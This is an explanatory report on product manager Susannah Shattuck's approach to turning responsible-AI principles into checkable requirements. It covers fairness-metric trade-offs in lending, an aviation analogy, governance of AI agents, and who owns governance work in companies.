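# Susannah Shattuck on Turning Responsible-AI Principles into Practice

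## Who is Susannah Shattuck, and why does she say principles are not enough?

Susannah Shattuck is a product manager who works in AI governance, the policies and processes an organization uses to decide how to build, use and check its AI systems. Between 2022 and 2024, as head of product at the software company Credo AI, she wrote and spoke about Responsible AI, the aim of building and using AI in line with values such as fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. By then, many companies and public bodies had published lists of such values. Shattuck argued that a list changes nothing until somebody works out what it requires of a particular system, and she proposed a way to do that.

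Credo AI's *Susannah Shattuck*, a biography for the company's 2024 summit, traces her interest in responsible AI to her time at IBM. She worked on the implementations team for Watson, IBM's line of AI products, and saw "all of the things that can go wrong" in developing machine-learning systems. She later built products at X, the laboratory formerly called Google X, and at Arthur AI, which makes software for monitoring models in use. At IBM, she also worked on detecting algorithmic bias in Watson OpenScale, according to The Org's *Susannah Shattuck*, a directory profile.

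Credo AI, founded in 2020, sells software that companies use to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess each one's risks and collect evidence that it meets the rules. The company says in its OECD catalogue entry, *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, that its policy packs turn laws, standards and a customer's own policies into standard assessment requirements and report templates. So when Shattuck argues that companies need checkable requirements, she is also describing what her employer sold.

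Shattuck appears to have left Credo AI. The Org now lists her as a senior product manager at Google, working on AI data and governance, but gives no date for the move. Credo AI (2025) advertised for a new head of product that October, which is consistent with her leaving. Her published arguments date from her years at Credo AI, and this report does not describe Google's position.

### Six tenets and an engineer

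Shattuck's slides for *Building “Responsible AI”*, a talk at the 2022 Data Council conference in Austin, list six tenets: fairness, transparency, safety and security, privacy, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In the talk's abstract, she promised to move past "buzzword bingo" to features that a product team can measure and manage.

Fairness shows why that is hard. Suppose a bank asks an engineer to build a fair model for approving loans. Two groups each have 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, but the engineer would still have to decide whether the different approval rates are fair.

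One common measure is the demographic parity ratio, the rate of favorable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in the most favored group. The second group's ratio is 40% divided by 60%, or about 0.67, which is poor, since equal approval rates would give 1. Another measure, the equalized odds difference, is the larger of the gap between the groups' true positive rates (the share of good borrowers the model approves) and the gap between their false positive rates (the share of bad borrowers it approves). The perfect model approves every good borrower and no bad ones in both groups, so the difference is 0, the best possible score.

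The engineer could raise the parity ratio to 1 by approving 50 people from each group. That would mean turning away 10 people in the first group who would have repaid and lending to 10 in the second who would not. But the true positive rate would then be 83% in the first group and 100% in the second, the false positive rate would be 0% in the first and 17% in the second, and the equalized odds difference would rise from 0 to about 0.17.

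Better engineering does not remove the conflict. If a share *p* of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is *p* times its true positive rate plus (1 − *p*) times its false positive rate. When *p* differs between groups, both measures can be perfect only if the true and false positive rates are equal. The model would then approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes it useless to the bank. Somebody has to choose between the measures, or decide how much of each gap to tolerate, and also choose which groups to compare. The word "fair" doesn't specify any of these choices, so an engineer told only to make the model fair will make them alone, perhaps without noticing.

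### The argument from aircraft

Shattuck made the general case in *What Is AI Governance and Why Should You Care?*, a November 2022 post on Credo AI's website that lists Ian Eisenberg and Catharina Doria as contributors. It ends with an invitation to contact the company for a demonstration.

Shattuck's post first defines governance in general as the policies and processes that guide a system, usually to increase its benefits and reduce its risks. Her example is a commercial flight. An aircraft has many parts from different manufacturers, all of which need regular testing. Flying it takes pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and air traffic controllers, who rely on tools, from torque wrenches to radar, and on the constant flow of data those tools provide. The parts, people, tools and data can keep the plane in the air only if rules coordinate them, including rules about which checks come before takeoff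 and what counts as ready to fly.

Shattuck writes that people can test a simple system, make mistakes and learn, but that a failure in a complex one, such as a plane crash, may do irreparable damage. She therefore argues that the people involved must think through the risks together before anything goes wrong.

She then compares the parts of an AI system to those of an aircraft. An AI system may combine several models, each trained on its own data and possibly from a different supplier. The people include data scientists, the business staff who decide where to use the system, regulators, and those affected by its decisions. The tools are those of MLOps (machine learning operations), the practices and software for building, deploying and monitoring models reliably. She uses "data" to mean information about the system itself: its accuracy, its scores on bias measures such as the two above,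 and signs that the data it receives in use have drifted from its training data. AI governance connects these parts so that the right people use the right tools to collect the right data and make better decisions about the system.

Shattuck concedes two differences. The first is that engineers have decades of knowledge about planes and much less about AI. She infers that AI governance has to rely less on fixed rules and more on oversight that can change with the technology, and she calls balancing this adaptability against standardization the central challenge of the field. Her inference is reasonable, but poor understanding of a technology can also be a reason for stricter rules, or for keeping it out of some uses until people understand it better. She does not weigh that alternative in the post.

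The second difference is that everyone agrees what a flight is for, whereas AI systems do many different jobs. Shattuck therefore argues that AI governance cannot be "one size fits all." Her example is a bank's model for predicting whether loan applicants will repay. The bank wants accuracy because bad loans cost money. US law also forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and gender, and requires the bank to be able to explain a refusal. Together these requirements define what Shattuck calls the "acceptable solution space." They would be different for a system with another job or in another country.

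### How far the comparison carries

The history of aviation supports only some of the conclusions Shattuck draws from the flight. She offers it as an illustration for general readers, so it would be unfair to hold her to every detail, but she relies on it heavily to persuade them.

The weakest part of Shattuck's argument is the claim about learning from mistakes, because aviation did a great deal of that. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of options for governing AI systems while they run, describes aviation as a regime that accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), on managing the risks of the most advanced AI, traces aviation's safety standards to the lessons of past failures. Shattuck's contrast conflates whether a harm can be undone with whether anyone can learn from it. A crash is irreversible for the people on board, but the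 industry can and does learn from it. Her contrast still supports the narrower claim that when a harm cannot be undone, learning afterwards comes too late for the victims, so precautions are worth taking.

Many failures of AI systems, however, can be corrected later. A bank that finds its model has been refusing sound applicants can reopen the cases, though both the bank and the applicants will have lost something. Shattuck seems to accept this elsewhere. On the podcast AI with Maribel Lopez, in *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI*, she said that eliminating every risk is neither possible nor practical, and that a good strategy leaves room for low-risk uses. In her Data Council slides, she also calls for regular audits, user feedback and a plan for when something goes wrong, which suggests she expects some failures.

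A larger gap in Shattuck's account is enforcement. Her description of a safe flight is mostly about coordination among people who want the plane to land. She counts regulators among the stakeholders of an AI system, but she says little about what happens when a company doesn't want to follow the rules. In aviation, an outside authority has long enforced them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that a 1958 law centralized US safety oversight and enforcement in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and credits this and later regulation with contributing to a more than thousandfold improvement in safety. Better engines and instruments presumably helped too. Even so, aviation's record supports outside enforcement at least as much as it supports internal process.

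The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that enforcement is weak. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the US House of Representatives, the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA," which the staff attributed to regulatory capture. According to Plane & Pilot's summary of the findings, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing employees had been carrying out certification duties that the FAA had delegated to them. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations.

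This is one case, and the account of its causes comes from one party's staff. But it is an awkward case for the comparison, because everything on Shattuck's list was there: tested parts, a large team, tools, data, and rules to connect them. She could fairly answer that the rules failed to connect them. According to the committee's staff, pilots did not know about MCAS, a flight-control feature vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and that is clearly a breakdown of coordination. Yet the staff attribute such lapses largely to commercial pressure and to a regulator too close to the company, and a better procedure would not obviously have fixed either.

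Another question is what the rules should measure. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, look to aviation and clinical trials as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting keep information reliable when private incentives would not. But deciding what to measure is easier in aviation, because people disagree far less about what makes a plane fit to fly than about what makes a loan decision fair. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's certification methods break down for AI systems, but that its standards for complete documentation could apply to the documents that govern those systems. If that is right, documentation standards are the part of aviation safety that transfers most easily, but complete documents do not show that a system behaves well.

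The comparison with aircraft supports the modest conclusion that people who share responsibility for a risky system should agree beforehand on what to check and who decides. It gives no reason to think that a company's internal process will be enough. The conclusion that matters most for Shattuck's later work is that each system needs its own requirements, and she bases it on a difference between AI and aircraft.

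### An earlier diagnosis, from medicine

Three years before Shattuck, Mittelstadt (2019) made a related case that principles fall short, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, by comparing AI with medicine. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had found them converging on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted on four grounds that principles would influence AI as they had influenced medicine.

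Mittelstadt found nothing in AI development comparable to four features of medicine. First, doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests, whereas a company's AI developers owe their main duty to its shareholders. Second, medicine has centuries of norms about what a good doctor does, many of them revised after terrible failures. Third, its methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and professional boards, have been tested. Fourth, a negligent doctor may face a malpractice suit or lose the license to practice. The gap in penalties has narrowed since 2019, notably with the European Union's AI Act, though that law does not license developers or give them a doctor's duty to the people their systems affect.

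Mittelstadt and Shattuck both hold that nobody can deduce a requirement from a principle without looking at the particular technology and its use, and both describe putting principles into practice as a continuing process. They disagree about why this work does not get done. Shattuck says the people around an AI system lack a shared understanding of who does what, with which tools and to what end. Mittelstadt thinks their interests conflict, which makes the work competitive rather than cooperative. A shared procedure helps with the lack of understanding. On conflicting interests, Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behavior, and that codes made a difference only when organizations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

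Shattuck and Mittelstadt also see disagreement about values differently. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts," meaning that reasonable people disagree about them for political and philosophical reasons, as they might over the two fairness measures in the loan example. Shattuck would have the organization state its goals clearly and then pick measurements, which she admits may be imperfect and will need revising. Mittelstadt worries that turning values into measurements oversimplifies hard questions to make them computable, and wants the disagreement to stay visible. Their remedies follow from their diagnoses of the problem. Mittelstadt's include binding accountability structures, independent audits, licenses for developers of high-risk systems, and scrutiny of whether a company's business is legitimate at all. Most of these require someone outside the company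 to act.

Mittelstadt's diagnosis is more complete than Shattuck's and fits the 737 MAX case better, but it is much less help to a team with a model to release. Mittelstadt observes that AI ethics has kicked the hard part, translating values into good practice, "down the road like the proverbial can," and the 2019 paper does not supply a method for doing this either. Shattuck tries to supply one with a four-step procedure for getting from a stated goal to something a team can check and act on. She calls the steps alignment, assessment, translation and mitigation.

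## How does a principle become a requirement for a particular system?

In her November 2022 post, Shattuck uses "operationalization" to mean taking an abstract goal, such as a fair and transparent system, and deciding what to measure and what to do to put it into effect. The goal comes from what the business wants, the law, industry standards, cultural expectations and, most of all, the system's role in a larger process. For example, a model that ranks films may work much like one that ranks job applicants, but a bad ranking of applicants can keep someone from getting a job.

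Shattuck's post only sketches the four steps. Credo AI's *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, a sequel from later that year, explains them.

### From alignment to mitigation

Alignment means writing the requirements. Some are technical, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on the gap between groups. Others concern the process, such as documents the developers must produce at each stage. Writing them takes people who know what the team can measure and people who know what matters legally, ethically and commercially in that setting.

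Credo AI uses fairness as its example. A company might want its hiring algorithm to select men and women at similar rates. Similar rates would make no sense for a system that detects breast cancer, because women get the disease far more often. Fairness there means that the system works equally well for each group.

The company calls these cases relatively straightforward, but both still require a hard choice. Equal selection rates in hiring can conflict with equal treatment of equally qualified applicants, much as the two fairness measures conflict in lending. And a system can be equally accurate for two groups of patients but far more dangerous for one of them. Suppose it screens 1,000 women from each group, and 10 in each group have cancer. In one group it misses 8 cancers and raises 2 false alarms, and in the other it misses 2 and raises 8. It is 99% accurate in both, so a useful requirement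 has to specify which kind of error matters.

Setting thresholds is even harder. Credo AI concedes that most uses of AI had no clear benchmark for what counted as good enough. It recommends that organizations publish what they measure, why they chose it and what they found, so that standards can emerge over time.

Assessment means checking the system against its requirements. Engineers test for bias and drift, but much of the evidence isn't numerical. Reviewers also read the team's analysis of harms and benefits, check that users can get documentation on the model and its data, and test the system's explanations with people it affects.

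Translation makes the evidence usable by people outside the technical team, such as a lawyer who may not know how to interpret a demographic parity ratio of 0.82. Credo AI suggests a dashboard of passed and failed requirements for internal reviewers; a regulator or user may prefer a report in plain language. Some information is lost in translation. If the threshold is 0.8, a ratio of 0.82 appears as a pass and 0.79 as a failure, although the difference may be due to only a handful of applicants.

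Mitigation means acting on the results. The team might retrain the model on more balanced data, or give people a way to report errors and seek redress. Credo AI's examples are all repairs or additions, and none involves abandoning the system, although the company expects the evidence to help people decide whether a system is safe to use.

### When the checks happen

Shattuck has described the same work in two other ways. Her Data Council slides set out checks across seven stages of development, from idea to monitoring. In August 2023 she and a marketing colleague presented a five-step version in a Credo AI webinar, *AI Governance 101* (2023). The webinar promoted the company's new AI registry, an inventory of the AI systems an organization builds, buys and uses. The three versions correspond roughly as follows.

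| Four steps (November 2022) | Five steps (August 2023) | Checks in the slides (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| – | 1. Register systems and identify risks | Review the use case |
| Alignment | 2. Apply controls according to risk | Agree on requirements |
| Assessment | 3. Gather and evaluate evidence | Assess data and models; review risk and compliance |
| Translation | – | Publish model documentation and disclosures |
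| Mitigation | 4. Define and assign mitigations | Plan for problems |
| Repeat the cycle | 5. Track changes in compliance | Audit regularly |

A control is a specific technical or procedural measure meant to reduce a named risk. The main addition in 2023 is registration. The argument for it is that nobody can set requirements for a system they don't know about, though registration was also the product Credo AI had just launched.

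Settling requirements early can prevent wasted work. In the slides, Shattuck advises teams not to spend time building a model that cannot provide explanations if a regulator requires them. She also wants engineers to assess the data before they assess the model, and to include responsible-AI measures in the model's training objective.

Credo AI's software stores requirements in policy packs. Credo AI's *Working with Policy Packs* describes each pack as a group of related controls that a customer attaches to a use case, meaning where, how and why the organization uses a model. A bank could attach one pack for credit law and another for its own policy to a lending system, then reuse both elsewhere. Reuse saves work, but it is in tension with Shattuck's view that no single set of requirements fits every system. A pack can include a test for unequal approval rates, but someone must still decide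 how large a gap is acceptable for a particular loan.

### One model, different requirements

Shattuck emphasizes the use case because the same model can be fairly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. *What everyone is getting wrong about AI Governance* (Shattuck, Doria and Aldana, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which a company could use to search internal documents or to help doctors reach a diagnosis. A wrong answer might waste an employee's afternoon in the first case and lead to the wrong treatment in the second.

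Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023), in *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, make the same point about face recognition. A model that poses little risk when it unlocks phones threatens civil liberties when police use it for surveillance. For example, one wrong match in 10,000 faces may be good enough for a phone, but if police scan a crowd of 100,000 people, the model will flag about ten innocent ones. Better accuracy would reduce that number, but some people object to the surveillance itself, and for them the right requirement may be not to use the system at all.

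Shattuck and colleagues conclude that the use case should determine the requirements for the model and its data. Because MLOps and model risk management both focus on the model, they argue, companies cannot simply adapt those processes. (Model risk management, strongest in banks, is the practice of validating models and limiting the harm from their errors.) Their post ends by recommending Credo AI's platform, which is a reason for some suspicion about its flat dismissal of existing processes.

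European law supports the main point. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems with the same underlying design. Under the EU's AI Act, the one that screens CVs is subject to the full duties for high-risk AI, while the one that summarizes meeting notes has only transparency duties. But the Act also places separate duties on the supplier of a general-purpose model. That seems right, because some faults are in the model itself and appear wherever it is used. If GPT-4 tends to invent facts, it will do so for both the employee and the doctor, and neither of their employers can retrain it.

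### The bank's model, with numbers

Shattuck gives no figures for her example of a bank's lending model, so the figures below are invented. They describe a model that makes mistakes, unlike the model in the earlier loan example.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 540 | 360 |
| Approved, would not repay | 60 | 90 |
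| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 90% | 80% |

The same 2,000 decisions can look unfair to group B, fair to both groups or unfair to group A, depending on the measure. The demographic parity ratio is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. US employment guidance treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Credit law has no such benchmark, but the model would fail this one if the bank adopted it. The equalized odds difference is 0, which means there is no disparity on that measure. In the last row, one in five loans to group B would go bad, against one in ten to group A. Group A could complain about this, because the bank seems to accept more risk from group B.

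To reach a ratio of 0.8 without refusing anyone in group A, the bank would have to approve 30 more people in group B. It currently refuses 550 people in that group, of whom only 40 would repay. If it cannot tell which ones, about 28 of the 30 extra loans would go to people who would not repay. The false positive rate in group B would rise to nearly 20%, and the equalized odds difference would rise to about 0.05. During alignment, somebody should decide whether the higher ratio is worth the additional unpaid loans and the larger gap in error rates.

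The legally relevant measure depends on the kind of loan and has changed since Shattuck wrote. The regulation under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to refer to an "effects test," under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination if it harmed one group more than others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed those references in a rule published in April 2026 and effective that July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The law firm thinks it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Lenders can still be liable for unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A ratio of 0.75 might therefore expose a bank to a federal claim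 over its mortgages but not its credit cards. Any policy pack that relied on the old regulation would need revising.

### Does the measurement hide the judgment?

Once the bank has written "equalized odds difference below 0.05" into its requirements, a moral choice looks like a technical one. Reviewers see that the model passed and may never learn that it would have failed another reasonable test. Mittelstadt raises this worry about turning values into measurements. Credo AI raises a related concern in a post, describing the work of turning principles into controls as "one of the most important, and least visible, challenges in AI governance."

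Shattuck anticipates part of this objection. She compares operationalization to setting KPIs, the key performance indicators a business uses to judge its progress. A KPI can be helpful and still miss something important about the goal, which people may notice only with time. The business then changes the KPI, and she thinks organizations should revise their measures of fairness in the same way.

Her reply works for flaws that nobody has noticed yet, but the bank's measures already disagree, and more experience won't make them agree. The bank will also struggle to learn from experience, because it never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. It can count approvals in each group, but without that information it has to estimate the true and false positive rates.

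Credo AI offers a better answer by advising organizations to publish what they measure and why. If the bank publishes its reasons for rejecting the parity ratio, applicants and regulators can at least see the judgment and dispute it.

### After launch

Shattuck also wants the checks to continue once a system is in use, because its behavior can change with its surroundings. Gamboa and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A hiring algorithm seems unbiased when a company tests it alone. The company then runs it alongside other personnel systems, and it begins to take in data from performance reviews that penalize behavior more common in certain groups. Over time, it learns to penalize applicants from those groups. A test of the algorithm alone could not have caught this, because the bias came from the reviews.

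The mechanism is plausible, and some forms of monitoring would miss it. If the company checks how well the algorithm predicts good reviews, the algorithm may look accurate for every group because those reviews contain the same bias. The demographic parity ratio would be more useful, since it would fall as the algorithm selected fewer people from the affected groups. So even a bank or employer with good reasons to prefer equalized odds at launch should probably monitor the ratio afterwards.

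In her slides, Shattuck recommends tracking fairness measures alongside the performance and drift figures that engineers already monitor. She also wants the organization to decide in advance who will fix a problem. That matters because a falling ratio shows that something has changed but not why, and someone has to find the cause.

### Agents that choose their own steps

A register of use cases is only useful if the organization knows roughly what each system will do. That is harder to know for AI agents, which plan a task, choose software tools and carry out several steps with little human involvement. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that an agent "will attempt things nobody anticipated" because the model selects its actions as it goes. Credo AI's recent proposals on agents come largely from Ehrik Aldana and are not Shattuck's. Credo AI named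 Aldana, her co-author on the 2024 post, as its head of product in July 2026.

An entry such as "customer service assistant" doesn't show whether the agent can only look up orders or can also issue refunds. Sharing an agent can also pass one user's access to another. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, quote a healthcare professional's example: someone with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then see the records through the agent.

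Elsayed and Jones, who work for Credo AI, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. Nearly all the interviewees thought an inventory of agents had to come first, but they also wanted maps of each agent's connections and records of the steps it took. In the survey, 80% rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical. The findings are good evidence of what companies want, but they don't show that any of it works. An inventory also misses agents that employees never register, and those may well be the riskiest.

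Nannini and colleagues, who are independent of Credo AI, also start with an inventory, which would cover the agent's actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Even this inventory may go out of date, because an agent can combine its tools to do things beyond its documented uses. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act.

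*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and treats the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" as a basic flaw. The European Commission has kept the concept but put more of the burden on providers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses. This helps to settle who is responsible, but it doesn't stop an agent from taking on an excluded use.

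Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives more practical guidance in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework still starts from the use case, but then covers what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them, whether anyone can undo its actions and how much it decides for itself. Because nobody can anticipate every risk, the framework also recommends a gradual rollout and continuous monitoring.

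One of its case studies comes from Dayos, an automation company that built an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could reverse the mistake, and whether a human could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

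This is close to Shattuck's method, except that Dayos sets requirements for each type of action within a single use case. IMDA gives no error rates for the agent, and some of the scoring looks doubtful. Attackers often try to trick help desks into resetting passwords, and resetting the password again does not recover stolen data.

Credo AI has moved in a similar direction. *The Era of AI Agents Has Arrived* (Aldana, 2025) announced a registry that records each agent's permissions, autonomy and limits. *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) introduced software that applies a customer's policies while the agent works. The software can allow an action, block it, refer it to a person or give the agent advice. For example, it could let an agent fixing a security bug read the code but not the stored credentials. The product launched as a research preview for one coding agent, Claude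 Code, and Aldana's account of its benefits is based on the company's own use of it.

Checking actions one at a time works for a rule such as "never read the stored credentials," but not for the fairness requirements Shattuck began with, because a demographic parity ratio can only be calculated across a set of loan decisions. If an agent took over the bank's lending, software could check each of the 2,000 decisions separately and find nothing wrong, even though the ratio was still 0.75.

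## Who should own the work, and does governance speed up adoption?

When a bank finds a parity ratio of 0.75 in its lending, someone must still decide whether that is a problem. In a late-2022 post comparing MLOps with AI governance, Credo AI argued that engineers cannot decide this alone. Credo AI presented the post to its newsletter readers as the company's opinion, so Shattuck may not agree with every detail.

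### Why engineers need other people

MLOps, the engineers' side of the work, starts only after a company has decided to build a system. Governance also covers the earlier questions of whether to build it and what risk is acceptable. Credo AI says engineers need help with questions such as what counts as an issue, how to address it, and how serious it must be before they drop other work to fix it.

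To answer a question about bias, the bank needs to know how lenders have treated different groups. It also needs a lawyer who knows which personal data it may use in its tests, an engineer who can measure the gap between groups, and a manager who can weigh the cost of closing it. The engineers' tools still matter, because nobody can trust a test result without a record of which model and data produced it.

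Sources differ on whether governance covers the decision to build a system. O'Reilly's *Delivering Business Value Through ML Governance* defines machine-learning governance as the management, control and visibility of MLOps, which leaves that decision out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to Credo AI. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, calls for an organization to study a system's context before making an initial "go/no-go decision."

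NIST also calls for documented roles and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Credo AI's post lists eleven kinds of participant, from data scientists to affected communities, but doesn't specify who decides when they disagree.

### Can a company adapt the processes it has?

Many large companies already have teams for privacy, cybersecurity and model risk. In their June 2024 post, Shattuck and colleagues ask whether a company can retrofit one of these processes to govern AI, and reply: "The answer is simple: no." They give four reasons:

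- Existing processes do not track use cases or show how data, model and use fit together.
- Most companies now plan to use generative models built by somebody else, while existing technical processes often assume full control over a model's design and training.
- The evidence sits in many places, including monitoring software, project-management tools such as Jira, and privacy and security systems. No existing process connects to all of them.
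- AI brings its own risks, such as invented facts and copyright infringement in a model's output, and its own laws, which existing processes do not cover.

In *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST recommends nearly the opposite, advising organizations to treat AI risks as part of their wider risk management, alongside cybersecurity and privacy, rather than in isolation. NIST expects this to be more efficient.

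ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, also allows for integration, and ISO describes aligning AI governance with its existing standards for quality and information security. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the standards share much of their structure and terminology.

SGS's *How ISO 42001 integrates seamlessly with ISO 27001 and ISO 9001* (2026) gives the example of a financial institution that uses AI to detect fraud. The institution keeps its existing asset registers, risk assessments and incident procedures, and adds fairness checks and controlled approval of model changes. SGS calls this "No duplication, only extension," but it is a certification company and has its own reasons to make integration look easy. NIST and ISO also offer recommendations, not results from companies that tried both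 approaches.

Even so, the four reasons mostly show that companies have new tasks, not that they need a separate process. A company can add use cases to a register it already keeps. New risks and laws require new tests and people who understand them, but an existing risk committee could review a bias test alongside a security test.

The point about outside models is only partly right. US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk already covered models bought from vendors, and it warned that even a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it. Generative models make the work harder because a bank may know very little about how the supplier trained them, so its staff have to rely more on testing the whole system in its intended use. The point about connections concerns software, and a company could also connect its existing risk system to Jira.

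However, privacy, security and model-risk staff could each approve the bank's lending system for their own areas while nobody considers the difference in approval rates. Someone needs authority over the whole use case. That could be a new role or committee inside the existing risk function. Forrester's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* reports that chief data officers who champion AI governance build on the data governance they already have. A young company with no risk function has less to adapt, so a separate process may suit it better.

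Shattuck and colleagues are closer to NIST's position than their "no" suggests, because they want AI governance to connect with existing privacy and security systems and bring together work companies already do. A company could accept most of their argument without buying another product.

### What happens when people share the work

Early interviews suggest that shared work can easily end up with no owner. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it outside their official jobs. One described raising a concern and facing the question "Whose job is this?" In most of the organizations, people could neglect the work without consequences.

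A few interviewees described a better arrangement, in which their organizations spread accountability across several teams but also had ways to hold each team to what it had promised. This suggests that shared accountability can work if everyone's part is explicit, although the study did not compare outcomes.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who did ethics work at technology companies. They found that colleagues were generally agreeable, but ethics staff often lacked the authority to require a change before launch. Product managers controlled the time and resources, and resisted recommendations that would cause delays. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up working relationships.

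When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers would ask, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer or legal standard. Credo AI is right that engineers cannot set such thresholds alone, but including more people in the decision does not guarantee that any of them can set one.

Both samples are small, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. But a much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), examined 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that several of the same problems persist. It found progress since 2023, including more dedicated roles, oversight boards and routine fairness testing. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often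 gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

Deng and colleagues also found that people in different professions struggle to understand each other. Engineers often cannot explain the results of a fairness test to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to turn a policy into instructions engineers can use. Shattuck's procedure depends on both groups doing these tasks well.

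Some employees don't think responsible-AI work concerns them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study based on observing governance and project meetings at one technology organization, found that practitioners' resistance to using the organization's governance tools was a more pressing problem than the need to refine them.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to overcome this at a startup where a governance officer had been doing the work alone. A workshop gave colleagues a sense of ownership but no legal expertise or extra time, and the officer remained responsible for compliance. Afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources.

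Whoever owns responsible-AI work is at risk if they have responsibility without power. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that chief information security officers may be blamed for AI incidents they cannot prevent. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended giving people at many levels a veto over AI systems. If many people hold a veto, it could slow decisions or be abused. A more workable arrangement would let many people contribute evidence but give one named executive the decision, including the authority to stop the launch.

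### How governance could speed up adoption

Shattuck presents governance as a way to use more AI, and use it sooner. Her posts and interviews suggest three ways this could happen.

First, controls could make a risky use acceptable. Shattuck's *Introducing GenAI Guardrails* (May 2023) announced Credo AI tools for managing generative AI. A company could filter what users type and what the model produces, keep prompts inside its own network, and give employees a protected "sandbox" for experiments. Dashboards would show governance staff how employees were using generative AI. Shattuck does not mention bans, but these controls can increase adoption only where a company would otherwise have forbidden, limited or postponed a use.

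Better information could also shorten sales. Shattuck wrote in *Introducing AI Trust Reports* (November 2023) that buyers didn't know what to ask vendors of generative AI, while vendors faced "long, slow sales cycles." Credo AI responded with a standard report on data privacy, cybersecurity, robustness and ethical risks, which would let a vendor answer common questions once instead of starting again with each customer. Shattuck gives no figures for the time saved, and the report would save little if buyers did not trust a vendor-written document.

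A company can govern low-risk uses more lightly, as Shattuck recommended in her September 2024 interview on AI with Maribel Lopez. NIST likewise says that low-risk systems may deserve lower priority and that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources.

In an invented example, a company is considering 100 uses of generative AI. Without new controls, it would approve 60 immediately and forbid 40. With the controls, 30 of those 40 become acceptable, but each review takes four weeks. If the company reviews everything, it launches 90 uses instead of 60, but the original 60 all start four weeks late. If it reviews only the risky 40, it still gains the extra 30, with almost no delay to the original 60.

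If the company would have allowed all 100 uses anyway, the same controls would reduce and slow adoption. They might still be worth having for safety, since the ten uses they stop may be harmful.

### What the evidence shows about adoption

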